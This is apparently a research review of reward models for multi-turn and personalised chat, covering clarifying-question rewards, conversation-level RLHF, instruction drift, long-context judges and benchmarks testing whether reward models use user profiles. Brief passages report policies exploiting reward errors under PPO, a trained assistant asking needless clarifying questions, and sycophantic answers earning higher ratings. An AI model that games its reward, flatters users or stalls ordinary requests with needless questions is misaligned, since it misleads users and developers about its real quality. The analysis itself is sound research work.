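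### Scoring a reply by where it leads

A forward-looking reward scores one reply by the conversations likely to follow it:

V(m | h, g) = average of R(h + m + future turns | g)

Here g is the user's goal, and the average is over possible futures. In the dinner example, the question would score 9 instead of 5, because it leads to a result that scores 9. The policy can then learn from a score for each reply while still optimizing for a good final result.

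People who compare single replies can't easily make this forecast. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators therefore favour complete but presumptuous answers, which teaches assistants to guess what an ambiguous request means. They instead score replies by looking one exchange ahead. They use datasets in which several annotators gave different answers to the same question, and treat each answer as what one simulated user wanted. A reply's score is the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they wanted.

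Suppose five people ask who won the last World Cup, and three mean the men's tournament while two mean the women's. Naming the men's winner satisfies three people and scores 0.6. Asking which tournament they mean, then answering correctly, satisfies all five and scores 1.0. If all five meant the men's tournament, both replies would score 1.0, and the method breaks ties in favour of the direct answer to discourage needless questions. Assistants trained this way had a 4–5% improvement in F1 over those trained on ordinary preferences. F1 combines the share of an assistant's answers that are correct with the share of users' expected answers that it gives.

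*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each candidate reply by simulating up to three further turns of conversation, with GPT-4o-mini playing a user who has a hidden goal. The reward adds a score for how well the result meets that goal to an LLM judge's rating of how engaging the conversation is, then subtracts a length penalty of up to 1. CollabLLM computes this reward from the simulated conversations without training a separate reward model.

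In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately but also removes common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks about the user's requirements first. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code. Both replies score zero for task success, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. When the reward accounts for the next two or three turns, it strongly favours the question.

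Wu and colleagues used these rewards to train an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B. On simulated maths conversations, its accuracy was 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the original model when prompted to ask questions. In a study of 201 people writing documents, users of the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original model and spent 10.4% less time.

The trained assistant also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. Some people in the writing study complained that it asked for information they had already given, an error that a reward model could catch by reading the history.

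Forward-looking rewards also depend on how realistic the simulated user is. In the dinner example, some real users might give up when the assistant asks a question, making the outcome worth 0. The question would still be the better reply on average unless more than 56% of users gave up. If offering menus immediately would have led to a result worth 8 instead of 4, that limit would fall to 11%. If the simulated user always answers, the reward won't account for the users who give up.

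### Learning from complete conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses preferences between finished conversations. In the main experiment, one language model teaches a topic to another that plays a student with a preferred way of learning. Gemini Ultra, rather than human raters, provided the preferences.

One experiment compared a policy trained on whole conversations with one trained on comparisons of single replies. The labeller of the single replies was told to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. Even so, Gemini Ultra rated the policy trained on whole conversations better 82% of the time when the policies had three billion parameters, but only 55% of the time when they had 770 million.

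In another comparison, the researchers played each conversation out to the end before labelling single replies. Training on whole conversations still won 59% of comparisons scored by a smaller judge. One likely reason is that a forecast of how a conversation will go becomes outdated as training changes the policy. For example, a question is worth asking only if the assistant uses the answer well, which it may not do early in training.

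Their best method, MTPO, trains a model to predict which of two conversations people would prefer, rather than to score each one. It then trains the policy to beat its own current version. MTPO can therefore handle circular preferences, where people prefer conversation C₁ to C₂, C₂ to C₃ and C₃ to C₁. No set of scores can represent these. With three billion parameters, a policy trained with one version of MTPO won 86% of comparisons against the policy trained with conversation scores.

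Rewards designed for conversations can also make an assistant worse at other tasks. *CollabSciReM* (2026) compares a reward like the one in CollabLLM with one designed for scientific conversations. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a multi-turn science test rose from 6.83 to 7.02 with the CollabLLM-style reward and to 7.15 with the scientific one. On another benchmark, both trained versions scored below the original model's 47.1%, and the one trained with the scientific reward scored 36.9%.

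### Failures that a reward should catch

Assistants can perform worse in a conversation even when the latest request doesn't depend on anything earlier. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants the same request alone and at the end of a conversation on related topics, and used GPT-4.1 to compare each assistant's two answers. A win rate of 50% for the answer given in conversation would mean the earlier turns made no difference. The win rate was 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B, but 53.2% for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-4.1 was given a judging prompt from a single-turn test, so it may have marked down some replies for sensibly not repeating earlier material.

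Assistants also follow standing instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations, using instructions from real chats, such as a request that all responses be snarky. Between the first turn and the last, average accuracy fell by 26% when users gave one instruction at the start, by 38% when they gave three at the start, and by 63% when they added the three one at a time. When instructions were added one at a time, the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by 40%. When users replaced an old instruction with a new one, accuracy recovered at first, then fell again.

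A latest-reply reward could catch a forgotten instruction if the reward model found the instruction in the history and recognised that it still applied. A conversation-level score is less suitable, because one forgotten instruction in 50 turns might barely change it, and the score wouldn't identify the faulty reply.

Checking whether a reply follows an instruction is much easier than finding the instruction in the conversation. The judge in SEQUOR receives each active instruction separately and only has to decide whether the reply follows it. In a test on single-turn replies, it was right 93.6% of the time. A developer could therefore use one model to list the user's current instructions and another to check each reply against the list, as in the checklist methods, though the second model wouldn't check any instruction the first had missed.

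### Accuracy when the history is long

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models and prompted judges choose between two answers as the context grows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most of the contexts are long documents rather than chats. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
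|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B (generative reward model) | 65.4 | 16.8 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B (generative reward model) | 59.5 | 52.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (prompted judge) | 74.9 | 32.8 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (prompted judge) | 61.4 | 64.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted judge) | 57.9 | 56.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-8B (prompted judge) | 53.9 | 23.4 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after LongRM training | 60.3 | 53.3 | 87.0 |

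A model that misread the context and guessed would still be right half the time, so a score of 0.8% means the model mostly failed to give a usable verdict. Tang and colleagues found that models often failed to follow the required output format when the input was long. They also found verdicts that contradicted the models' explanations.

Not every model lost accuracy as length increased. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B had their highest accuracy at 128,000 tokens, possibly because the comparisons at that length were easier, so the scores can't isolate the effect of length. In a more controlled test on two kinds of task, with different answers to judge at each length, four models did well on inputs under 1,000 tokens but fell below 50% at 4,000. TurnWise's conversations, which have up to eight turns, reach about 4,700 tokens, so even an ordinary chat can exceed 4,000.

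To train a model for long contexts, Tang and colleagues first find the passages that matter for a judgment and have a strong model judge the answers from those passages alone. The model being trained must then reach the same verdict from the full text. A further stage rewards explanations that match the verdict. The training improved Qwen3-8B's results at every context length shown but lowered its RewardBench score from 81.5% to 78.1%. Two scalar reward models, which can't make formatting errors, were already more accurate and gained only about 2 points from similar data.

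Chats may pose a different problem from long documents. A document usually stays the same while the model answers a question about it, but a user can change her mind. If she asks for short replies in turn 3 and more detail in turn 20, a reward model that finds only the earlier request will penalise the reply she wants.

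## Whether reward models use the context they are given

A reward model can receive a user's profile or latest instruction and still rank responses without using it. Even so, its accuracy may look good, because many of the compared responses differ in ways that matter to nearly everyone.

### The controls a test needs

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of responses, each labeled with the response a particular user prefers. In 80 of the pairs, nearly everyone would make the same choice, perhaps because the other response contains an error. In the other 20, the choice depends on the user. A reward model that judges general quality perfectly but ignores the user's profile gets the 80 right and about half of the 20, so its accuracy is about 90% when the profile is included in the input. A developer who tested the model only with the profile included could mistake it for a good judge of the user's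 tastes.

Changing the context exposes the mistake. The table shows how often two imaginary models would choose the response she prefers, assuming the other user shares her preference in half of the 20 disputed pairs.

| Context in the input | Model that ignores it (%) | Model that uses it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| Her own profile | 90 | 100 |
| Another user's profile | 90 | 90 |
| An instruction to prefer the worse response | 90 | 10 |
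| An instruction to choose at random | 90 | 50 |

Comparing her own profile with no profile shows whether the context helps. Almost any relevant text might improve a model's judgment, so the other user's profile tests whether the help comes from information about her. The two instructions test whether context can override the model's usual judgment of quality. The preference-reversal data described earlier need fewer of these controls, because judging general quality doesn't help there.

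The test also has to measure changes in the gap between two responses' scores, not just changes in the scores themselves. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) conditions a reward model on seven-part user profiles, which include how the person used the like and dislike buttons over the past 30 days. A record of frequent dislikes could lower every response's score without changing any ranking.

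Prompted judges add a further difficulty because they can give different verdicts on the same input. To account for this, *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) audits seven judges by reversing the scoring scale, so that 1 is best and 5 is worst, while keeping the written criteria the same. It then compares the resulting disagreement with how much each judge's verdicts differ on a repeat run. The same correction applies when profiles are swapped. If a judge changes 10% of its verdicts on a repeat run, a 12% change after swapping profiles is mostly noise.

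### Replacing a user's records with matched ones

Another user's profile is a fair control only if it resembles the original in everything except its owner. For example, if a user asks about kettles and her own records are about kitchen equipment, a stranger's records about football differ in topic as well as owner.

*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by replacing records in a user's history with similar records from other users. Each record has a context, such as the text of a product review, and an action, such as the star rating the user gave. The original and its replacement are matched on task, topic, length, relevance to the current request and, where possible, date. Their actions need not match, because the action shows the user's taste.

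The experiment tested a text generator, not a reward model. It measured how much the records raised the per-token log-probability that the generator assigned to the correct output, compared with no records. The last column of the table shows how much the records differ from the originals on the matched properties, with 0 for a perfect match.

| Records in the prompt | Gain over no records | Mismatch |
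|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Matched records from other users | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Random records from other users | 0.012 | 0.180 |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 | 0.191 |

Swapping in matched records removes 0.017 of the gain, or about 40%. Swapping the whole profile removes 0.036, which makes almost all of the gain look personal, but the additional loss comes from using less relevant records, whoever they belonged to. Some of the 0.024 that remains after the matched swap could still be personal if the other records in the prompt were the user's own, as they are in the paper's training procedure, which swaps one record at a time. Liu and colleagues found matches for 87.5% of the records and left out the others, which may include the most distinctive ones.

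To apply the same control to a reward model, one would keep both responses fixed, replace the user's records with matched records from other people, and check whether the difference between the two responses' scores changes. If the model improves just as much with other people's kettle reviews, it has learned about kettles rather than about the user.

### Instructions that should erase or reverse a preference

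In 2024, Pitis and colleagues tested models with two instructions that a model should not be able to follow just by judging ordinary quality. The nonsense instruction describes a game in which responses should make no sense and ratings should be random. The negative instruction asks for bad examples and for higher ratings for poor responses. They added each instruction to comparisons from Chatbot Arena and Preference Bench, then measured how often the models still chose the originally preferred response. The ideal rate is 50% for the nonsense instruction, and lower is better for the negative one.

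| Model | Chatbot Arena: none / nonsense / negative (%) | Preference Bench: none / nonsense / negative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (scalar) | 77.1 / 71.8 / 71.9 | 88.8 / 59.7 / 46.7 |
| Mistral RM (scalar) | 77.6 / 66.7 / 64.8 | 89.4 / 80.8 / 50.5 |
| CARM (scalar, fine-tuned) | 77.2 / 53.5 / 51.8 | 91.3 / 54.2 / 29.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B (prompted judge) | 77.8 / 45.2 / 35.2 | 91.6 / 28.9 / 30.8 |
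| GPT-4 Turbo (prompted judge) | 72.0 / 49.8 / 39.3 | 85.4 / 49.3 / 30.9 |

On Chatbot Arena, UltraRM hardly responded to an instruction to rate at random, and still agreed with the original preference 71.8% of the time. Fine-tuning the Mistral RM on preference reversals to produce CARM reduced this agreement from 66.7% to 53.5%, close to the ideal of 50%.

The negative instruction was harder for CARM. If CARM had exactly reversed its usual ranking, its score would have dropped from 77.2% to 22.8%. It dropped to 51.8%, a little under half of the full drop. By the same measure, GPT-4 Turbo made about three-quarters of the full drop and UltraRM about a tenth.

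The nonsense scores are difficult to interpret because the instruction combines two requests. Llama 3's 28.9% on Preference Bench suggests that it was selecting the less sensible response rather than choosing at random. GPT-4 Turbo's scores near 50% look ideal, but giving every response the same low rating would also have produced them, because ties were broken at random.

These are also strange requests, and UltraRM did much better with ordinary criteria. Training on comparisons in which the better answer always wins does little to teach a model what "prefer the worse one" means, but the model may still respond properly to "the reader is a doctor".

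### Newer tests with reversed criteria

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues ran a similar test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), using medical conversations from HealthBench, where clinicians wrote specific criteria for each case. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether a response met a criterion, then judged the same response again after another language model had reversed the criterion's meaning. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for responses written by Gemma and 32.2% for those written by Llama.

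Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct. If the reversal turns "recommends a blood test" into "advises against a blood test", a response that never mentions one fails both, so the verdict should stay the same. When the researchers kept the criterion but replaced a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict also changed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Either the judge was weak at the whole task, or many of the generated responses didn't satisfy or violate the criterion as intended.

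Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the response. It did better than chance, with some scores above 0.8. Criteria differ in how hard they are to meet, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable this way. A judge can therefore seem to apply a rubric when it has mostly learned which kinds of criteria responses tend to pass.

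These results come from one small, older prompted judge, so they don't update the 2024 results for scalar reward models or show how current large models would do. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) is closer to the scalar case. It removed the question from the input and left only the worked solution to a reasoning problem. The rewards changed relatively little, generally less than when it removed parts of the solution. This is weak evidence that a reward model ignores user profiles, because a worked solution often makes the problem obvious, and removing the question is a milder test than substituting a different one.

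### What the pairs in Personalized RewardBench measure

The tests so far use instructions and criteria. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether reward models can work from a user's history. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, or society and culture. Each user's profile consists of the ten past posts most relevant to the question. The benchmark also lists, for each question, the aspects the user wanted the answer to cover.

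Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses from the same question, profile and list of aspects, but the prompt for the rejected response described the aspects as things the user did not expect to see. Both responses could therefore draw on the user's past, and both had to stay within 100 words.

Five annotators scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers regenerated those that drew complaints. The preferred responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93 across the three subject areas for covering what the user wanted, while the rejected ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49. The preferred responses also scored higher on general quality, by a smaller margin, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the responses differ only in how well they suit the user. Helpfulness averaged 4.89 to 4.97 for the preferred responses and 4.30 to 4.55 for the rejected ones, and the preferred responses scored a few tenths higher on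 factuality and relevance.

This helps to explain the benchmark's headline result. The best accuracy was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions, in a comparison that left the profile out of the input. Ma and colleagues present this as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation, but it shows only how accurately models judge these pairs without the profile, not whether they would ignore it if they had it.

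It goes well above 50% because much of what users wanted is what anyone would want. In one example, a student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The preferred response recommends an open conversation with the supervisor and suggests what to propose. The rejected one advises the student to move towards a more exciting discipline and never says whether to tell the supervisor. A reader can tell which response answers the question without seeing the student's profile.

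Style also helps a little in predicting which response is preferred. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers on some of the benchmark's pairs, using features such as sentence length and the frequency of words like "the" and "of". On other pairs, the classifiers were right 61% to 65% of the time without any information about the question or the user. The researchers rightly take this as a sign that style can't solve the benchmark, but it also means that 50% is the wrong baseline. Several of the reward models they tested scored within or below the classifiers' range.

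### Raw profiles and inferred criteria

One experiment tested the same reward models with no profile, with the ten past posts pasted in, and with a list of criteria inferred from those posts. Pasting in the posts lowered accuracy. When the models were given the inferred criteria instead, accuracy returned to the level without a profile and often exceeded it.

The criteria came from a planner, a language model that Ma and colleagues trained on other questions from the same source. It takes the question and the past posts and lists the aspects the user is likely to want. The reward model then scores each response against this list and doesn't need the posts.

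When Gemini 3 Flash received the true list of aspects along with the profile, its accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.1%. It could therefore match responses to stated criteria almost perfectly, and its lower accuracy without the list came from not knowing the aspects. The matching was easy, though, because Gemini had written one response to cover those aspects and the other to avoid them.

The planner's success is weaker evidence that the profile was useful. The planner is also given the question, and "communication with supervisor" is easy to predict from a question about telling a supervisor something. It also learned in training what kinds of aspects this dataset contains. The three inputs don't include criteria from a planner given only the question, or given the question with a different user's posts. If those criteria worked equally well, the planner's benefit would come from the question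 and not from the user's profile.

### Fine-tuned models with and without profiles

Ma and colleagues also trained reward models to take information about the user as input. They trained on personalised data from Chatbot Arena, which has no user profiles, so they used a language model to summarise each user's past questions into a short persona. The table shows accuracy on Personalized RewardBench, averaged over the three subject areas, for five methods on two sizes of Llama model.

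| Method | 3B, without → with profile (%) | 8B, without → with profile (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4 → 68.5 | 59.2 → 61.1 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 64.0 → 66.1 | 64.3 → 65.3 |
| VPL | 54.9 → 56.3 | 64.2 → 66.6 |
| PAL | 58.6 → 52.7 | 49.9 → 55.3 |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3 → 67.1 | 60.2 → 59.9 |

Across the ten combinations, the profile raised average accuracy six times and lowered it four times. The most accurate model was the smaller Bradley-Terry model without the profile. Ma and colleagues point out that the profile helped the larger model in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject. It helped the smaller model in only 5 of 15. They suggest that a profile is more useful to a model that was doing badly without it, which fits PAL on the larger model, where the profile raised accuracy from chance to 55%. On the smaller model, PAL started at 59% and lost almost 6 points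 with the profile.

The contrast is smaller than the column headings suggest. For Bradley-Terry and SynthesizeMe, the version "without" a profile still received some of the user's context, and the other version added a persona summary, so those rows measure the value of the summary. Comparing a profile with no user context might show larger effects in either direction.

The training data may also have done little to teach the models to use the persona. A person's past questions show her interests, but many of her choices between two answers won't depend on those interests. In earlier experiments on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, most ways of using a person's history improved predictions by a few points at best. The training personas were also short summaries, whereas the benchmark provides users' full posts.

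### Explicit personas and retrieved memories

A test with raw histories requires a model both to work out what a user is like and to choose the response that suits them. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates these two tasks. Its 8,298 comparisons are built around 200 invented personas, each with an occupation, a personality and preferences. Some questions were written for a persona, and others are general questions that the researchers matched to one. Groups of nine people chose the response that was both helpful and best suited to the persona. The researchers put pairs in the easy set if one answer was clearly less personal, and sorted closer pairs into medium and hard by how much the raters agreed.

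With the persona in the input, the best scalar reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, was right 79.0% of the time, and the best prompted judge, GPT-4.1, was right 80.0% of the time. On the easy questions written for a persona, the reward model scored 85.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.6%, but the reward model did slightly better on the hard ones. Another reward model, ArmoRM, scored only 54.2% on the easy questions.

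These scores have the problem described at the start of the section. Tao and colleagues had a different reward model rate the responses for verbosity, and found that the more verbose response was correct in 84% of the easy comparisons written for a persona, 70% of the medium ones and 61% of the hard ones. Personal answers tend to contain more detail, so a model could do well on the easy set by preferring detail, whoever the user was.

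Tao and colleagues ran a control for this, though only with chat and reasoning models acting as judges. They gave the judges either the full persona, retrieved "memories" (online content that would interest the persona) or no information about the user. The full persona gave the best results on every task, while the retrieved memories mostly did no better than giving no information.

In one case, a user from northeast China asks what to eat to recover faster after skiing. The search returned material on a fat-loss diet but nothing about where the user lives, so the judge could not take the cold climate and local food into account. The persona also had an advantage because the responses tailored to a user were written from the persona's own fields. A judge with the persona could look for the same details, while the memories might not contain them.

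Tao and colleagues also trained two small reward models on 10,000 pairs of responses, which improved the models' results. GPT-4o-mini was given the persona when it wrote the preferred response, but not when it wrote the rejected one. A model can learn to tell the two apart by favouring any answer that looks personal. To learn whether an answer suits a particular person, it would also need pairs in which the rejected response is tailored to someone else.

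### Why histories help less than descriptions

Ma and colleagues attribute the damage from raw profiles to unfamiliar input. Most reward models train on a prompt and a response, and adding ten old posts on other topics makes the input unlike their training data. This is plausible for scalar models, but they weren't trained on one-sentence criteria either, and UltraRM benefited greatly from one. The length and irrelevance of the posts must therefore matter more than their presence. Unfamiliarity is also a poor explanation for the results with retrieved memories, because chat models routinely work with retrieved text.

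If the models rely on general quality, that would fit their high accuracy without profiles and UltraRM's reaction to the nonsense instruction. It wouldn't explain why accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues pasted in the posts. The posts affected the scores, because a model that ignored them would have been as accurate as before. The models may have rewarded responses for repeating details from the posts. The rejected answer to the bored PhD student mentions her work in ethnomusicology and her interest in open-source ethics, and the preferred answer mentions neither.

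Models' difficulty inferring what a user wants from the history explains more of the evidence. Models did well with true criteria and better with an explicit persona than with memories, and converting posts into criteria undid the harm the posts had caused. Consistent with this, Seo and Lee found that judges could barely identify the right checklist from a person's history. Noise makes the inference harder. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the text generator did best with five retrieved records. With ten, the number Ma and colleagues used, quality was slightly lower, and the records did more harm than good in 32% of cases, up from 23%.

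Better inference would not close the whole gap, because some of what a user wants from an answer isn't in her history. The aspects in Personalized RewardBench come from what each user said they needed for a particular question. For example, if a student has never written about her supervisor, even an excellent reader of her old posts would have no reason to expect that she wants advice on talking to her supervisor.

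## Whether conditioning improves the resulting answers

Even a reward model that used a user's history perfectly would be useful only if it led to better answers. To find out whether it does, developers have to use it to choose responses or to train the model that writes them, then have someone judge the results.

### Why accuracy on fixed pairs may not carry over

Pairwise tests check which of two responses the reward model scores higher, but Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of many. In Best-of-N, overrating a bad response therefore does much more damage than underrating a good one.

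Suppose 5% of a policy's answers needlessly mention the user's job. These answers are worse than the rest, but the reward model scores them highest, and it makes no other mistakes. It would pick the better answer in about 90% of random pairs. But if it picked from 16 candidates, the user would receive one of the worse answers 56% of the time, because that is how often the set would contain at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56).

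Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because the policy learns to write more of these answers. If mentioning the job adds 3 points to the score, and the drift penalty β is 1, their share rises from 5% to

0.05e³ / (0.05e³ + 0.95) ≈ 51%

Without the penalty, it would approach 100%. The reward model's accuracy on the test pairs would stay the same, because neither the model nor the pairs would change.

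### Six reward models put to use

Ma and colleagues tested whether accuracy on Personalized RewardBench predicts how useful a reward model is. They paired six scalar reward models with a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. In the Best-of-N test, they used each reward model to pick one of 16 answers to each question. They also trained the policy against each reward model using reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For both tests, they prompted a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to score how well the answers covered the aspects each user wanted. The table averages the results over the three subject areas.

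| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark (%) | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None (original policy) | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between benchmark accuracy and the judge's scores was 0.257 for Best-of-N and 0.371 for PPO. It was lower for two earlier sets of personalised comparisons, drawn from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, at 0.086 each for Best-of-N, and 0.029 and 0.143 for PPO.

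The correlations Ma and colleagues report are too weak to support their claim that accuracy on their benchmark is "a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy". A random ranking of the six reward models would do at least as well about a third of the time for Best-of-N and a quarter of the time for PPO. Swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking could produce the benchmark's whole lead over its rivals on Best-of-N. The paper's narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy don't make a correlation across six models any more certain.

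The benchmark ranked the most useful model first, which is what matters to a developer who needs only one. But it ranked InternLM2 1.8B last, with accuracy close to chance, although that model came second in both tests.

Two of the six PPO policies scored below the original policy. The one trained against Skywork 8B scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions but only 0.022 on society and culture, even though the reward model was more accurate there. Ma and colleagues had set the penalty for drifting from the original policy to zero, so the policies could freely exploit any error in the reward. That could explain the low scores, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

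The study doesn't test conditioning, because the reward models scored answers without the users' profiles. With every reward model, Best-of-16 still scored 0.04 to 0.09 higher than a single answer. A measure of how well answers cover a particular user's wishes can therefore rise a good deal even when the reward model has no information about that user.

### What the PLUS win rate measures

Nam and colleagues report a much larger effect. They took two new prompts for each of 308 PRISM participants who were not in the training data. GPT-4o answered each prompt with and without the participant's PLUS summary, and the answers written with the summary won 72% to 28%. For GPT-4.1, the result was 69% to 31%.

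Each comparison used the same assistant and prompt and varied only the summary. PLUS's reward model neither selected the answers nor trained the assistant, so the experiment tests the summary as an instruction to an assistant rather than as an input to a reward model.

The judge was another reward model, not the participants. Nam and colleagues had trained it to use participants' survey ratings of what they wanted from an assistant, which they treated as the ground truth. In their earlier tests, these ratings made predictions of PRISM choices only slightly more accurate, so the judge's scores probably depend mostly on general quality. A summary that asks for a balance of detail and brevity might make GPT-4o's answers score higher with this judge for almost any participant. Giving GPT-4o another participant's summary would show how much of the 72% depends on using the participant's own.

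### Choosing among answers already written for the user

Ma, Zhang and Zhao, who also worked on Personalized RewardBench, reached a less favourable result for personas in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026). They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 64 candidates for each request, with the user's profile in the prompt. They scored each candidate with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words it shares, in the same order, with a reference text. The available gain is the best candidate's score minus the score of a single candidate.

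Four public reward models with seven or eight billion parameters received the profile as input, but captured at most 23% of this gain on any of nine datasets. On the three question-answering datasets, the answers they chose were no better than a single sampled answer.

The researchers also prompted a judge with a SynthesizeMe persona and tested it on three datasets of explanations for why a product or business suits a user. The judge compared the candidates in a knockout tournament and achieved only 1–2% of the available gain, no better than a generic judge without the persona.

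Their own ranker is a small network with 2.8 million parameters. It reuses the generator's internal representations of the request, the profile and the candidate:

score = f(h_request, h_profile, h_candidate)

The researchers trained it to predict each candidate's ROUGE-L relative to the other candidates for the same request, which requires no preference labels. If the system keeps the representations from generation, it can score 64 candidates in about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a typical reward model in the study.

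The researchers then compared the ranker with six personalised methods, all choosing from the same 64 candidates. VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe used the same internal representations and about the same number of parameters as the ranker. The personalised methods could also learn from labelled comparisons based on up to eight of each user's past interactions. The table shows the average ROUGE-L of the chosen candidates.

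| Selector | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Preference Optimization | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| The paper's ranker | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| Generic judge | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.138 |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe persona | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |

Giving each user someone else's fitted parameters or context changed the result by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, including the ranker. The ranker led the persona judge by 0.02 to 0.07, so almost none of that lead can come from user-specific information.

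Ma, Zhang and Zhao explain this by noting that the generator had already used the profile, so the selector only had to judge which candidate was closest to what the user would have written. But if it hardly matters whose profile the selector has, the selector may have learned only the general features of each dataset's reference texts, such as their usual length and phrasing. The prompted judges had no such training, which could explain much of why they did worse.

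### The limits of word overlap

Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether an answer suits someone. If the reference is "great coffee, slow service", then "great service, slow coffee" gets a ROUGE-L of 0.5 even though it reverses the meaning, while "superb espresso but sluggish staff", which preserves it, gets 0.

The ranker's choices also scored highest on BLEU, another measure of word overlap, on all nine datasets. This suggests that the ranker hadn't just learned the quirks of ROUGE-L, since the two measures agreed on the best candidate in only 12–37% of cases. But both measures count shared words, and the paper leaves a human study for future work.

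Some of the available gain is luck. If 64 candidates were equally good and their overlap with the reference varied only by chance, the best would still score about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. No selector could capture that part of the gain without seeing the reference, so 1–2% may somewhat understate the persona judge's performance.

The references aren't always the user's own words either. The paper says the target user wrote them in all nine datasets, but its question-answering references come from Personalized RewardBench, where Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers.

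### Judgments by real users

The blind PRISM-X comparison by Kirk and colleagues avoids both word overlap and artificial judges. It included an ordinary Llama model, an assistant given a written description of the participant, and two assistants fine-tuned on PRISM ratings. Both fine-tuned assistants were versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained with direct preference optimisation, without a separate reward model. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a vector for each participant.

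| Assistant | Chosen after one reply (%) | Rating after the conversation, compared with ordinary Llama (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a vector for each participant | 31.8 | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5 | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0 | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7 | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of people. Adding the individual vector raised ratings by only another 1.5 points. Putting the description in the prompt made the answers worse, which conflicts with the PLUS result. Outdated preferences probably don't explain the conflict, because 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier still described what they wanted. The two studies also used different assistants and different descriptions, which may explain it.

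Length explains part of these results. The fine-tuned assistants wrote longer first replies, and the prompted one wrote the shortest. Each extra 100 characters raised the odds that a participant chose a reply by 57%. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the assistant with individual vectors still beat ordinary Llama, but the prompted assistant's disadvantage in participants' choices and rankings was no longer significant.

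People may prefer an answer that is worse, for example because it is more sycophantic. A prompted judge scored the fine-tuned assistants half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and each extra point of sycophancy was associated with ratings 2.25 points higher. Specific, concrete answers had a stronger association with higher ratings, at 4.9 points. Both associations account for answer length, but they don't prove that either trait caused the higher ratings.

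Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. When it read the same conversations, it chose the participant's favourite assistant only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o's overall ranking reversed the top two assistants, so it got the comparison between individual and pooled training wrong.

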